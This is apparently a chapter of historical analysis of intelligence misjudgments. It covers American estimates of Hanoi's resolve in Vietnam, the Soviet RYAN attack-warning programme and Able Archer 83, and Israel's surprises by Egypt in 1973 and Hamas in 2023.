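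Planners combined this with ideas about limited war, especially Schelling's. In the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), Mai Elliott, a historian of the RAND Corporation (a research institute with close ties to the Air Force), explains their reasoning that the side that can credibly threaten more pain has the advantage, because its opponent must either accept that pain or back down. Most of the damage therefore had to stay in reserve. Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that began on 2 March 1965, moved gradually north towards the factories around Hanoi and Haiphong. The historian Mark Clodfelter (2015) writes that its designers assumed North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, was a "rational man" who would stop supporting the Viet Cong to save those factories.

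In a simple model, Hanoi would keep fighting as long as q × V was greater than K, where V is the value it placed on unifying Vietnam, q is its own estimate of the chance of succeeding if it fought on, and K is the further losses it expected. Bombing was meant to raise K, and the ground war to lower q. If q was 0.5 and V was 20, Hanoi would stop once K passed 10, but if V was 100, K had to pass 50. American planners needed to know all three quantities. They could estimate part of K, but they had no measurement of V, and q depended on how long Hanoi thought the Americans would stay.

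American officials assumed that Hanoi would accept only limited losses to win the South, and that enough punishment would make it give up. This seemed plausible because, as Mueller (1980) explains in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, Washington wasn't threatening to overthrow the northern government, which could give up the South and survive. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said in 1967 that his forces would "go on bleeding them until Hanoi wakes up".

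### The crossover point

On the ground, Westmoreland pursued a strategy of attrition. His goal was the crossover point, at which the Communists would lose soldiers faster than they could replace them. In April 1967 he told President Johnson that the Communists had reached it in March in all but the two northernmost provinces of South Vietnam.

The intelligence agencies' own figures show how much the crossover point depended on which areas were counted. In *NIE 14.3 66* (1966), a joint estimate, they judged that the Viet Cong could recruit and train 7,000 to 10,000 men a month, or 84,000 to 120,000 a year. The CIA expected Communist losses of 65,000 to 75,000 in the first half of 1967, or 130,000 to 150,000 a year, counting the dead, captured, seriously wounded and deserters. The southern insurgents would therefore fall short by 10,000 to 66,000 men a year, so in the South alone the crossover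 point was near.

But North Vietnam had more than two million physically fit men aged 15 to 49, and about 110,000 more reached draft age every year. Hanoi could cover the shortfall even if it needed many of them for other work. The estimate allowed for the possibility that Hanoi would respond by sending more men south. Mueller reports that Defense Department analysts found it physically impossible to exhaust the North's supply of fighting-age men, although some military leaders hoped to. The size of the enemy force was also in doubt. The CIA warned in August 1966 that its figure of around 110,000 southern irregulars might need "drastic upward revision".

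Even a true crossover, with enemy losses exceeding recruitment, would have been evidence about capability rather than resolve. A government that is running out of soldiers may negotiate, lower its ambitions for a while, or call up younger men, and the ratio of losses to recruits doesn't show which it will do.

### Bodies and hamlets

The war had no front line, so commanders could not show progress by the cities they had taken and used statistics instead. McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had made his name applying statistics to air operations in the Second World War, and he wanted briefings full of numbers. But *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, leaves open whether the military would have collected far fewer statistics without him.

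Officials took the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight, as a measure of how close the enemy was to breaking. Officers had reason to inflate it because their superiors judged them by it, and Mueller adds that soldiers often counted bodies twice or included civilians. The count also missed some deaths, since the Communists hid their dead and nobody could count those killed by distant artillery. The official total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765.

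Attempts to check the body count did not settle whether it was accurate. One study compared the 1966 count with 70 captured enemy documents and found agreement to within 1.8%. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office reviewed the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30% too high. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a former officer, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and two thirds replied. Of those who replied, 61% called the count "often inflated", 26% said it was accurate within reason and 3% thought it too low. Mueller notes that the first two answers are compatible, so a general could have believed both.

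The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, covered more than 12,000 hamlets. Each month the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A to E on eighteen indicators, half concerning security and half concerning development, and a computer combined the grades. Officials used the results to state what share of the population the government controlled. At the end of 1967 the system rated about two thirds of the population as living in relative security. A few weeks later, during the Tet holiday, the Communists attacked more than a hundred towns and cities.

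The advisers were grading their own work. Few spoke Vietnamese, so they relied heavily on the South Vietnamese district chief, whose reputation also depended on the grade. From 1970, a revised version of the system asked advisers factual questions and had a computer calculate the grades, which made it harder to choose a flattering result. The data were still useful, and *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a much later statistical study, used them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. But the system was built to record territorial control, and an A for a hamlet in the Mekong Delta was not evidence about Hanoi's determination.

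The grades could also mislead when the enemy chose to hold back. The countryside grew calmer after the heavy fighting of 1968, and *Implementing the Village System* describes observers who concluded that the Communist movement in the South was finished. The political scientist Richard Betts, replying to Mueller's article, argues that the calm came partly because the North Vietnamese were avoiding battle and saving their strength while American troops went home. North Vietnam invaded with fourteen divisions in 1972.

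### What prisoners told RAND

RAND's study of Viet Cong motivation and morale came closest to assessing the enemy's will directly. McNamara wanted to know who the insurgents were. After about 145 interviews with prisoners and defectors, RAND's first team concluded that the Viet Cong were highly motivated and saw the Americans as successors to the French colonial rulers. The team briefed John McNaughton, McNamara's assistant secretary for international security affairs. According to people in the room, he replied that if they were right, the United States was fighting on the wrong side. Elliott says Washington had already committed itself by then.

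Leon Gouré, a RAND analyst, then turned the research to how American operations, especially from the air, could hurt the Viet Cong. He reported that air power was weakening their morale and their faith in victory. He also argued that villagers blamed the Viet Cong for the bombing because their presence had brought the planes. Gouré briefed McNamara regularly, and Rostow and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were receptive too.

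Some of his colleagues objected strongly. The first team had found that bombing drove angry villagers towards the Viet Cong, and others pointed out that bombing had not broken German morale in the Second World War. Konrad Kellen, who also studied captured soldiers for RAND, concluded that their morale was higher than German soldiers' had been in that war, and he could not see how anyone could break it.

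The interviews recorded what prisoners and defectors told researchers working for their enemy. People who have surrendered are likely to be less committed than those still fighting, and prisoners may say what they think their interviewers want to hear. Both biases would make enemy morale look weaker than it was, so Kellen's finding of strong morale is harder to dismiss than Gouré's finding of weak morale. Gouré's optimistic reading could have won attention without anyone faking evidence, because it suited the Air Force and, in Elliott's account, McNamara badly wanted to believe that the war was going well.

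### Who judged Hanoi better

The Pentagon ran two war games in 1964 to test American plans. The first, from 6 to 9 April, had three teams of about fifteen players each, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third China, while a control group decided the results of each move. When the American team bombed, the North Vietnamese team sent more troops south. The American team then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China as in Korea, and a retreat that would damage American credibility.

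In September more senior people played, including Bundy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. That game also ended in stalemate. In the game, the player acting as president sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and the real president sent one on 8 March.

The games were not independent evidence of Hanoi's resolve, since people in Washington decided how Hanoi would behave. Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the Hoover panel, points out that several players on the North Vietnamese side had commissioned or heard RAND's first, pessimistic findings. But the games did make American officials spend several days pursuing Hanoi's aims, which body counts did not require. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes a 1962 game about Laos in which the Communist side said that it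 had been playing to win, even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be playing not to lose.

Intelligence analysts reached a similar view that November, in a working group preparing options for Johnson. They argued that losing the factories would barely affect most North Vietnamese, who lived in largely self-sufficient villages. They also thought Hanoi expected American will to erode. In October, however, the agencies had judged that gradual bombing would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its attacks for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly expecting more attacks.

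The fullest assessment was the CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, dated 26 August 1966. The agency found that after almost eighteen months of bombing, North Vietnam's transport system was working better than when the bombing began. Morale was weakening in parts of the Viet Cong, but units still fought as well as before. In the analysts' view, the Communists had beaten France in 1954 without destroying its army, by making the war politically unbearable in Paris, and hoped to do the same in Washington. The CIA concluded that no pressure it could identify would force a major change in their strategy in the next eight or nine months.

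Its longer forecast was less accurate. If the pressure continued, the analysts expected Hanoi to reconsider its strategy by late spring 1967 and most likely move toward some form of negotiation. Hanoi did change its strategy in 1967, but it chose to prepare the Tet offensive, which was not among the three options they listed. They also thought that Hanoi overestimated American opposition to the war and drew false parallels with France. Hanoi judged American resolve better than they expected. Although some 30,000 Communists died in the Tet offensive, Washington stopped adding troops in March 1968.

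### Why the warnings changed little

Some of the doubts never reached the president. When Johnson met his advisers on 19 November 1964, McNamara, Rusk and William Bundy, who chaired the working group, did not mention its intelligence officers' scepticism, and the final report left out their dissent. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results of the war games went beyond McNamara. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer.

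LeMay had a point, and later defenders of heavier bombing have taken it up. The historian Mark Moyar observes that the games mostly tested gradual pressure, and argues that Hanoi agreed to peace only after Washington bombed at full force in 1972. But the January 1973 agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, a large part of what Hanoi had been fighting for, and they won the war in 1975.

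Johnson also had his own reasons to escalate. He wanted to keep Vietnam quiet until he had won the November 1964 election, and afterwards to protect his domestic programme. H. R. McMaster, a historian and former national security adviser, argues that gradual pressure appealed to Johnson because it let him put off choosing between withdrawal and a large war. Moyar thinks Johnson expected a long and bloody war but believed leaving would be worse, because he feared losing much of East Asia.

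If so, a better estimate of Hanoi's resolve might not have changed Johnson's mind. The earlier escalation formula gave doing nothing a value of zero. With B = 1 and C = 4, escalation was worthwhile only if p, the chance that the adversary would fight on, was below 20%. If Johnson instead gave abandoning South Vietnam a value of −3, escalating was better than withdrawing whenever 1 − 5p was greater than −3, or p was below 80%. In 1965 McNaughton put the odds of success by 1968 at even. At p = 50%, escalation had an expected value of −1.5, which was worse than zero but better than −3. Betts supports this reading. He writes that, with few exceptions, leaders had no illusions about the enemy's capabilities, and that over-optimistic estimates played only a marginal role in policy.

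The CIA's 1966 study may have had more effect on McNamara. Seven weeks after it was finished, he told Johnson that enemy morale had not broken and that Hanoi meant to wait the Americans out, and he recommended levelling off both the bombing and the troop increases. The Joint Chiefs objected, and by 1968 there were more than half a million American troops in Vietnam. Those who wanted to continue could also cite the study's suggestion that Hanoi might reconsider by spring.

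### Hanoi's losses and those of other wars

Mueller asked whether expecting Hanoi to break had been unreasonable. Discounting the official count, he estimated 500,000 to 600,000 Communist battle deaths. That was 2.5% to 3% of a population of 20 million, which included the North's 16 million people and the southerners he took to be on its side. He compared that percentage with losses in a hundred international wars since 1816, compiled by the political scientists J. David Singer and Melvin Small.

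| Side and war | Battle deaths as a share of pre-war population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| **Vietnamese Communists** | **2.5–3%** |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| Britain, First World War | 2.0% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| China and North Korea, Korean War | under 0.2% |

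Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in Mueller's comparison had lost as much as 2% of their population. Those that had were mostly states fighting for survival in the world wars, and even Japan surrendered after losing about half the share that Hanoi did. Mueller concluded that American leaders had made a reasonable mistake about a nearly unique opponent. His ranking depends somewhat on which population he divided by. Dividing by all 30 million Vietnamese gives losses of 1.7% to 2%, which is still very high.

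The comparison also uses the total for the whole war, which nobody had in 1967. Adding the CIA's estimates for 1965 and 1966 to its projection for early 1967 gives at most 285,000 losses, including prisoners, wounded and deserters, or 1.4% of Mueller's 20 million. An analyst who knew the historical record could still have thought that the breaking point was near.

Betts and Frederick Brown, a State Department official, both replied that Mueller had compared the wrong things. The North Vietnamese regarded the South as part of their country, and Brown saw the war as the latest stage of an old struggle for independence. Mueller answered that Hanoi, unlike Tokyo in 1945, could have retreated to its pre-war position and tried again later. Both points matter when estimating Hanoi's resolve. If resolve depends on the stakes, as Kertzer argues, the average war is a poor guide to one in which a government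 is fighting to reunite its country.

The body count should also have raised Washington's estimate of the enemy's breaking point. Suppose that, of every hundred states, 95 would give up before losing 2% of their people, four would give up between 2% and 4%, and one would not give up at any level an enemy could inflict. At the start, the chance of facing a state that will not give up is 1%. Once the enemy has lost more than 2% and is still fighting, the 95 are ruled out and the chance is one in five. These numbers are invented, but the chance would rise whatever the exact figures. Bearing losses that a less determined state would refuse to bear is an index of resolve in Jervis's sense. Each rise in the count, if true, was therefore evidence that the breaking point was higher than Washington had assumed, but officials read it mainly as evidence that they were getting closer to it.

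### Better data

Accurate statistics would have corrected some of Washington's misjudgments. An honest count of recruits and losses on both sides of the border would have exposed the weakness of the crossover point sooner, and ratings by people with no stake in the result might have tempered the optimism of late 1967.

Even an exact body count would have left V as uncertain as before. In another estimate, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam*, CIA analysts judged that Hanoi had the means to fight on for at least another year, but that whether it would do so also depended on political considerations "not treated in this estimate". On 18 January 1968, less than two weeks before Tet, CIA analysts wrote in *Alternative Interpretations of Hanoi's Intentions* that the evidence was either insufficient or open to opposite readings.

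Information about Hanoi's plans would have been more useful. Another CIA study concluded that by early 1966 Hanoi's leaders had agreed to accept a military stalemate if necessary and wait for American will to break. Unlike Washington in 1950, Hanoi apparently had a plan that a spy could have found. Ho even announced it in 1966, saying that if the Americans wanted to fight for twenty years, his side would too. But Johnson had also promised that his country would not grow tired, and a program comparing the two speeches would have had little basis for judging which promise was more credible.

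An AI system given the wartime files could have compared Hanoi's losses with those of past wars in seconds and identified the disagreement among RAND's analysts. But if its designers had trained it to predict hamlet grades or enemy dead, it would have learned to reproduce the advisers' and officers' reports, including their exaggerations. Designers today might similarly train a system on counts of targets struck.

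## The Soviet RYAN programme: a computer score for the risk of attack

American statistics made Hanoi look closer to giving up than it was, but a Soviet programme of the following decade made a cautious adversary look ready to attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, called it RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with the word for "surprise" in front. It combined a computer model, which scored Soviet strength against American strength, with a worldwide search for signs that the West was about to strike.

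Most of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified the report in 2015 with passages blacked out, including the names of many sources. The Board admitted that it had not seen the individual data in the model, so its description is second-hand.

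### The score

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s. Later in the decade it told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model was mainly meant to identify unstable situations in which Soviet decline might tempt the United States to strike first. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

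The program reduced all this to one number, which expressed the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power as a percentage of that of the United States.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power |
| 70 | Soviet Union safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

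Some KGB officers had hoped that new technology would gradually raise the score, but it fell. The Board gives no earlier scores, so the speed of the fall is unknown. The KGB sent the Politburo monthly reports based on the model. If the score had dropped below 40, KGB and military leaders would have told the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would then have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. However, it found no link between the model and any military plan, and no sign that the Politburo had prepared for a score below 40.

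The KGB was right that Soviet forces were vulnerable. Soviet bombers were not on alert, and only 15% to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea. American simulations that imitated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

The model measured Soviet vulnerability, but not whether anyone wanted to attack. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The main evidence against this was decades old. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. Because the score included Soviet figures, the assumption also meant that a fall in Soviet currency reserves would have raised the apparent risk of an American attack, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

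The score also depended on its weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 60% of American military power and 30% of American economic power. Equal weights give a score of 45. Giving the military figure two thirds of the weight raises the score to 50, while giving the economic figure two thirds lowers it to 40, the critical threshold. A Politburo member who saw only the total could not have known that a specialist's choice of weights could determine whether the score indicated an emergency.

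The Board thought the score would have appealed to the Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and the model appeared scientific. This is a reasonable guess, but the Board had no record of a leader relying on the score.

### How reports fed the alarm

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He gave a special institute until November 1981 to tell officers abroad which warning signs to look for, and refused its requests for more time. Some officers in the field thought the resulting requirements were poorly conceived.

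The loop that followed had four steps. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, is the main public source for how it ran.

1. **Moscow sent out a list.** In February 1983 the KGB ordered its London station and others in NATO countries to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack. Later lists mentioned banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. The Board's summary of the requirements includes the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings.
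2. **Officers reported.** Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. None of the London political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. But they kept sending alarming material to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky later wrote that stations had to report such information even when they doubted it.
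3. **The doubts dropped out.** Reports went to Moscow without context and usually without naming a source. In March 1984 the London station sent news of a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a British air base, as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". An officer had taken it from a newspaper. Later that month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles.
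4. **Moscow asked for more.** Headquarters treated the reports as support for its fears. It praised London for reporting a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, and it sent stations its own alarming interpretations of NATO documents.

The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". The newspaper story and the BBC report both came from British news coverage of cruise missiles, but they reached Moscow as two urgent cables from a KGB station. A reader there could count them as two separate pieces of evidence, the same mistake a leader makes by counting four acts of restraint as four pieces of evidence.

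A long list of indicators also produces matches when no attack is coming. By 1986, the KGB and its allies had settled on 292 indicators. If each had just a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear every month on average. The number of matches therefore means little unless analysts know how many matches officers under the same orders would report in peacetime. If reports tripled after Moscow demanded more, the increase would be evidence of that demand, not of a greater risk of attack.

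At least some KGB officers saw this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Its author, Markus Wolf, headed the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch. Major General Shapkin of the KGB warned that a large number of Western measures could mislead them, and recommended keeping only the indicators indispensable to a surprise attack. The KGB also planned to give officers abroad general tasks derived from the list instead of the list, both to keep it secret and to avoid stock answers. These corrections were sensible, but they came in August 1984, three years after Andropov's speech.

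### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet proxy wars in the Middle East had led to an invasion of Western Europe, and NATO turned to nuclear weapons when it could not stop the advance. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several alert stages to general alert. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, some of the new features matched what the KGB had listed as possible signs of attack. American crews also repeatedly referred by mistake to B-52 bomber flights as nuclear "strikes".

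US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners thought these could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The missiles' published range of 1,800 km was too short for that, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put it at 2,500 km.

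The Board described the Soviet reaction as unparalleled for an exercise of this kind. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. From 4 to 10 November the air forces stopped almost all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready. According to Gordievsky, the KGB sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about a reported alert at American bases. But the Board saw no large-scale preparations for war and wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

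American forces did not raise their own readiness in response. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, had advised against it, without knowing how worried Soviet leaders might be. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Most of the Soviet measures became clear to American analysts only after the exercise.

In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies reviewed these events and concluded "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The agencies explained the talk of war as propaganda. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes President Reagan's more tentative reaction to the warning signs that the CIA's director sent him that June: "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

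The Board objected less to the agencies' conclusion than to their giving only one. It wanted each plausible explanation to come with a rough probability and an estimate of the damage if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts gave propaganda an 80% chance and genuine fear 20%. If the fear was real, ignoring it might do 20 units of damage, because a provocative exercise could set off a war. If the talk was propaganda, taking it seriously might do one unit of damage, from a few cancelled manoeuvres. The expected damage is then 0.2 × 20 = 4 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from respecting it. In this example, a government should act on the less likely explanation unless the chance of genuine fear falls below about 5%.

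### Whether the war scare was real

Nate Jones, Tom Blanton and Lauren Harper (2015) published the Board's report for the National Security Archive after a twelve-year effort to get it declassified, and concluded that the war scare was real. Jones has argued elsewhere that Soviet leaders feared Able Archer might be cover for an attack and prepared for one. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) made a similar case from newly released State Department documents, writing that the superpowers had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

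In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that this account relies on American documents and on Gordievsky, whose story later authors repeated until it seemed to have many sources. No one has found the telegram he described in any archive. Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records, along with interviews with Soviet officials, and found no leader who thought an attack was coming.

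Miles's best evidence includes the Politburo's conduct. It held an emergency meeting after the downing of the Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt with domestic affairs. East German military intelligence had described the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, while the Board put it at 11 November. The exercise moved to simulated nuclear use on 9 November, when a leadership expecting a disguised attack would have been most afraid.

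Miles's evidence has weaknesses too. Most of the relevant Soviet archives are closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers at the time, told an interviewer in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing. But the Board cites a report that in 1984 Akhromeyev called war "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before Germany's attack in 1941. Andropov was also inconsistent. In July 1981, two months after his alarming speech to the KGB, he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He may have exaggerated to make the KGB work harder, or reassured an ally, or changed his mind.

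On the available evidence, Soviet leaders were probably not close to launching a strike in November 1983. They were probably more worried than usual about an American attack, since the unusual military measures are hard to explain otherwise. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Guillem Colom Piella (2024) agrees with Miles that there was no nuclear crisis, but grants that nobody has satisfactorily explained some of the Soviet movements.

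### How far the leaders trusted the model

If the Board is right, the Politburo received a falling score every month while the KGB's reports seemed to confirm the danger. But the Board wrote that it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. Jones's case requires that leaders trusted the KGB's reports, but not that they trusted a computer. The telegram Gordievsky described asked officers for information about American bases, and his account does not show that a low score prompted it.

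Miles concludes that nobody would have based a nuclear decision on RYAN, because in 1983 it was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB did not create a division for RYAN until July 1984. Colom Piella found in the Stasi files that the project began in 1979 as a test of computers in intelligence analysis, began operating only in 1984 and may never have worked fully.

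Many officials also doubted the machines. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. Wolf called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his view at once. Miles takes this response as a sign that Soviet commanders neither expected an attack nor had much confidence in their own technology.

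The two sides may be using one name for different things. The Stasi files that Miles and Colom Piella used are mainly about the list of warning signs and a future computer system to analyse them. The Board describes a model of national power that was running by the end of the 1970s, and Miles does not discuss its 100-point scale. So even if the warning system was unfinished in 1983, the Politburo could still have been receiving the score, though the score's existence does not show that anyone believed it.

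In 1981, before KGB stations had a list of signs to report, Andropov told the KGB that the United States was preparing for war. The programme therefore did not create his fear, though its reports seemed to confirm it and could have strengthened it or justified it to others. The Board dates the change in Soviet attitudes to 1984 and 1985, when the expected attack had not come and illness, death or dismissal had removed several of the leaders who feared it most. In January 1985 a senior friend of the acting head of the London station answered with an expletive when he tried to discuss RYAN with him at KGB headquarters.

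## Egypt 1973 and Hamas 2023: restraint staged to deceive

Before the 1973 and 2023 attacks on Israel, Israeli intelligence had a firm idea of how an enemy who did not want war would behave, and the enemy largely behaved that way. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. Israeli analysts had seen the Egyptian exercise that was cover for the attack but explained it away. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led thousands of attackers across the border. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

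### Egypt and "the Concept"

In the 1967 war, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and took the Sinai peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. Military Intelligence, then the only body that assessed intelligence for the Israeli government, drew from that victory a rule that Israelis came to call the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973, described it as the belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

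The rule had good support. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reported that Egypt's generals thought the same way, according to Uri Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures* (2025), a Hebrew-language comparison of 1973 and 2023. Long-range attack aircraft are also hard to hide, so Egypt's lack of them looked like an index of its intentions.

President Anwar Sadat made this index irrelevant without faking it. In late October 1972 he told his senior commanders that diplomacy was deadlocked and that he wanted to go to war without waiting for more weapons. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles were now dense enough to protect an army that crossed the canal and stayed close to it. Egypt still lacked the aircraft it needed to reconquer the whole of Sinai, but that no longer meant it would not attack. The Mossad obtained the minutes of the meeting, but Eli Zeira, the head of Military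 Intelligence, and Yona Bandman, its chief analyst on Egypt, still refused to believe that Egypt would fight without the aircraft.

In April 1973 several excellent sources warned of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack in mid-May. One was Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to Sadat and son-in-law of the previous president. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on an alert that lasted into August and cost, by the lower estimates, about $10 million. No attack came, so Zeira appeared to have been right.

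According to Bar-Joseph, Egypt had planned to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria wanted stronger air defences first. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack that month and had staged the scare to mislead Israel. Israeli analysts had therefore either mistaken a delay for proof that there had been no plan, or Sadat was teaching them to ignore mobilisations. Either way, they became surer of the Concept, and an officer who wanted to call up reservists in the autumn had to explain why this alarm was different from the one in May.

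### October 1973

Egypt practised crossing the canal twice a year, so military activity there was common. When another exercise began on 1 October, a Mossad source warned that it was cover for war. Israeli observers on the canal saw huge ammunition convoys and soldiers clearing minefields, and photographs taken on 4 October showed an unprecedented deployment. Military Intelligence attributed all this to the exercise, and when some signs no longer fitted, it attributed them to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack. It put Syria's build-up down to a wish for revenge after Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian fighters on 13 September. Because the analysts had an explanation for every sign, hardly anything they saw could count against the Concept, and they kept calling war a "low probability".

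Zeira had also promised the cabinet in April that he would give several days' warning. For this he relied partly on two listening devices that Israel had planted near the canal to intercept messages between an Egyptian army headquarters and the general staff. He refused to have them switched on in the days before the war, despite pressure from senior officers. Prime Minister Golda Meir, her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and Elazar knew what the devices were for and believed they were working, so they could take the lack of warning as a sign that Egypt was not preparing to cross.

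Marwan's warning that war would begin that day arrived before dawn on 6 October. Israeli commanders expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon.

The Agranat Commission blamed the surprise on the analysts' stubborn adherence to the Concept, a promise of warning that it found groundless, and the analysts' misreading of the warnings they received. It recommended removing Zeira, his deputy for research and Elazar, but found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he was given. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* notes that the inquiry concentrated on career officers and left voters to judge the politicians.

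Bar-Joseph also thinks the politicians did better than their intelligence chief. When Dayan heard on 24 September that Syria was reinforcing its side of the Golan Heights, he said that losing two or three villages there would be a catastrophe and wanted the defences strengthened. By 6 October Israel had 188 tanks on the Golan instead of the usual 77. Dayan could justify the tanks without an estimate of Syrian intentions, because Syria had a large army close to Israeli civilians, with no serious obstacle between them, and so even a small chance of attack was reason enough.

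### Hamas keeps quiet

Fifty years later, Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting. After eleven days of war in May 2021, commanders of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) thought they had deterred Hamas. According to a summary of the military's inquiry, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the working assumption was that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war".

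Much of the evidence was Hamas's restraint. It stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, wrote in late 2022 that Hamas no longer even considered responding to Israeli strikes in Gaza. Tamir Hayman, who headed Military Intelligence until 2021, had compared Hamas to an older brother who watches a reckless youngster being taught a lesson.

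Hamas also seemed to want what Israel was offering. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira 2025), a study for an Israeli military research centre, describes how Israel let Qatari money into Gaza, gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, and came to believe that both sides wanted to avoid war. Hamas's restraint looked sincere because standing aside while a rival fought Israel was awkward for a movement devoted to armed struggle, and because losing the permits would have hurt families across Gaza.

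Hamas was preparing to attack throughout. Its leaders first decided on a mass attack in November 2016 and were almost ready by September 2022, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *First Israeli report into Oct 7 published*. That same month Aharon Haliva, Hayman's successor, publicly predicted at least five years of quiet in Gaza. In the month before the attack Hamas revived protests at the border fence as a distraction, as Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, and then kept completely quiet for the last 24 hours.

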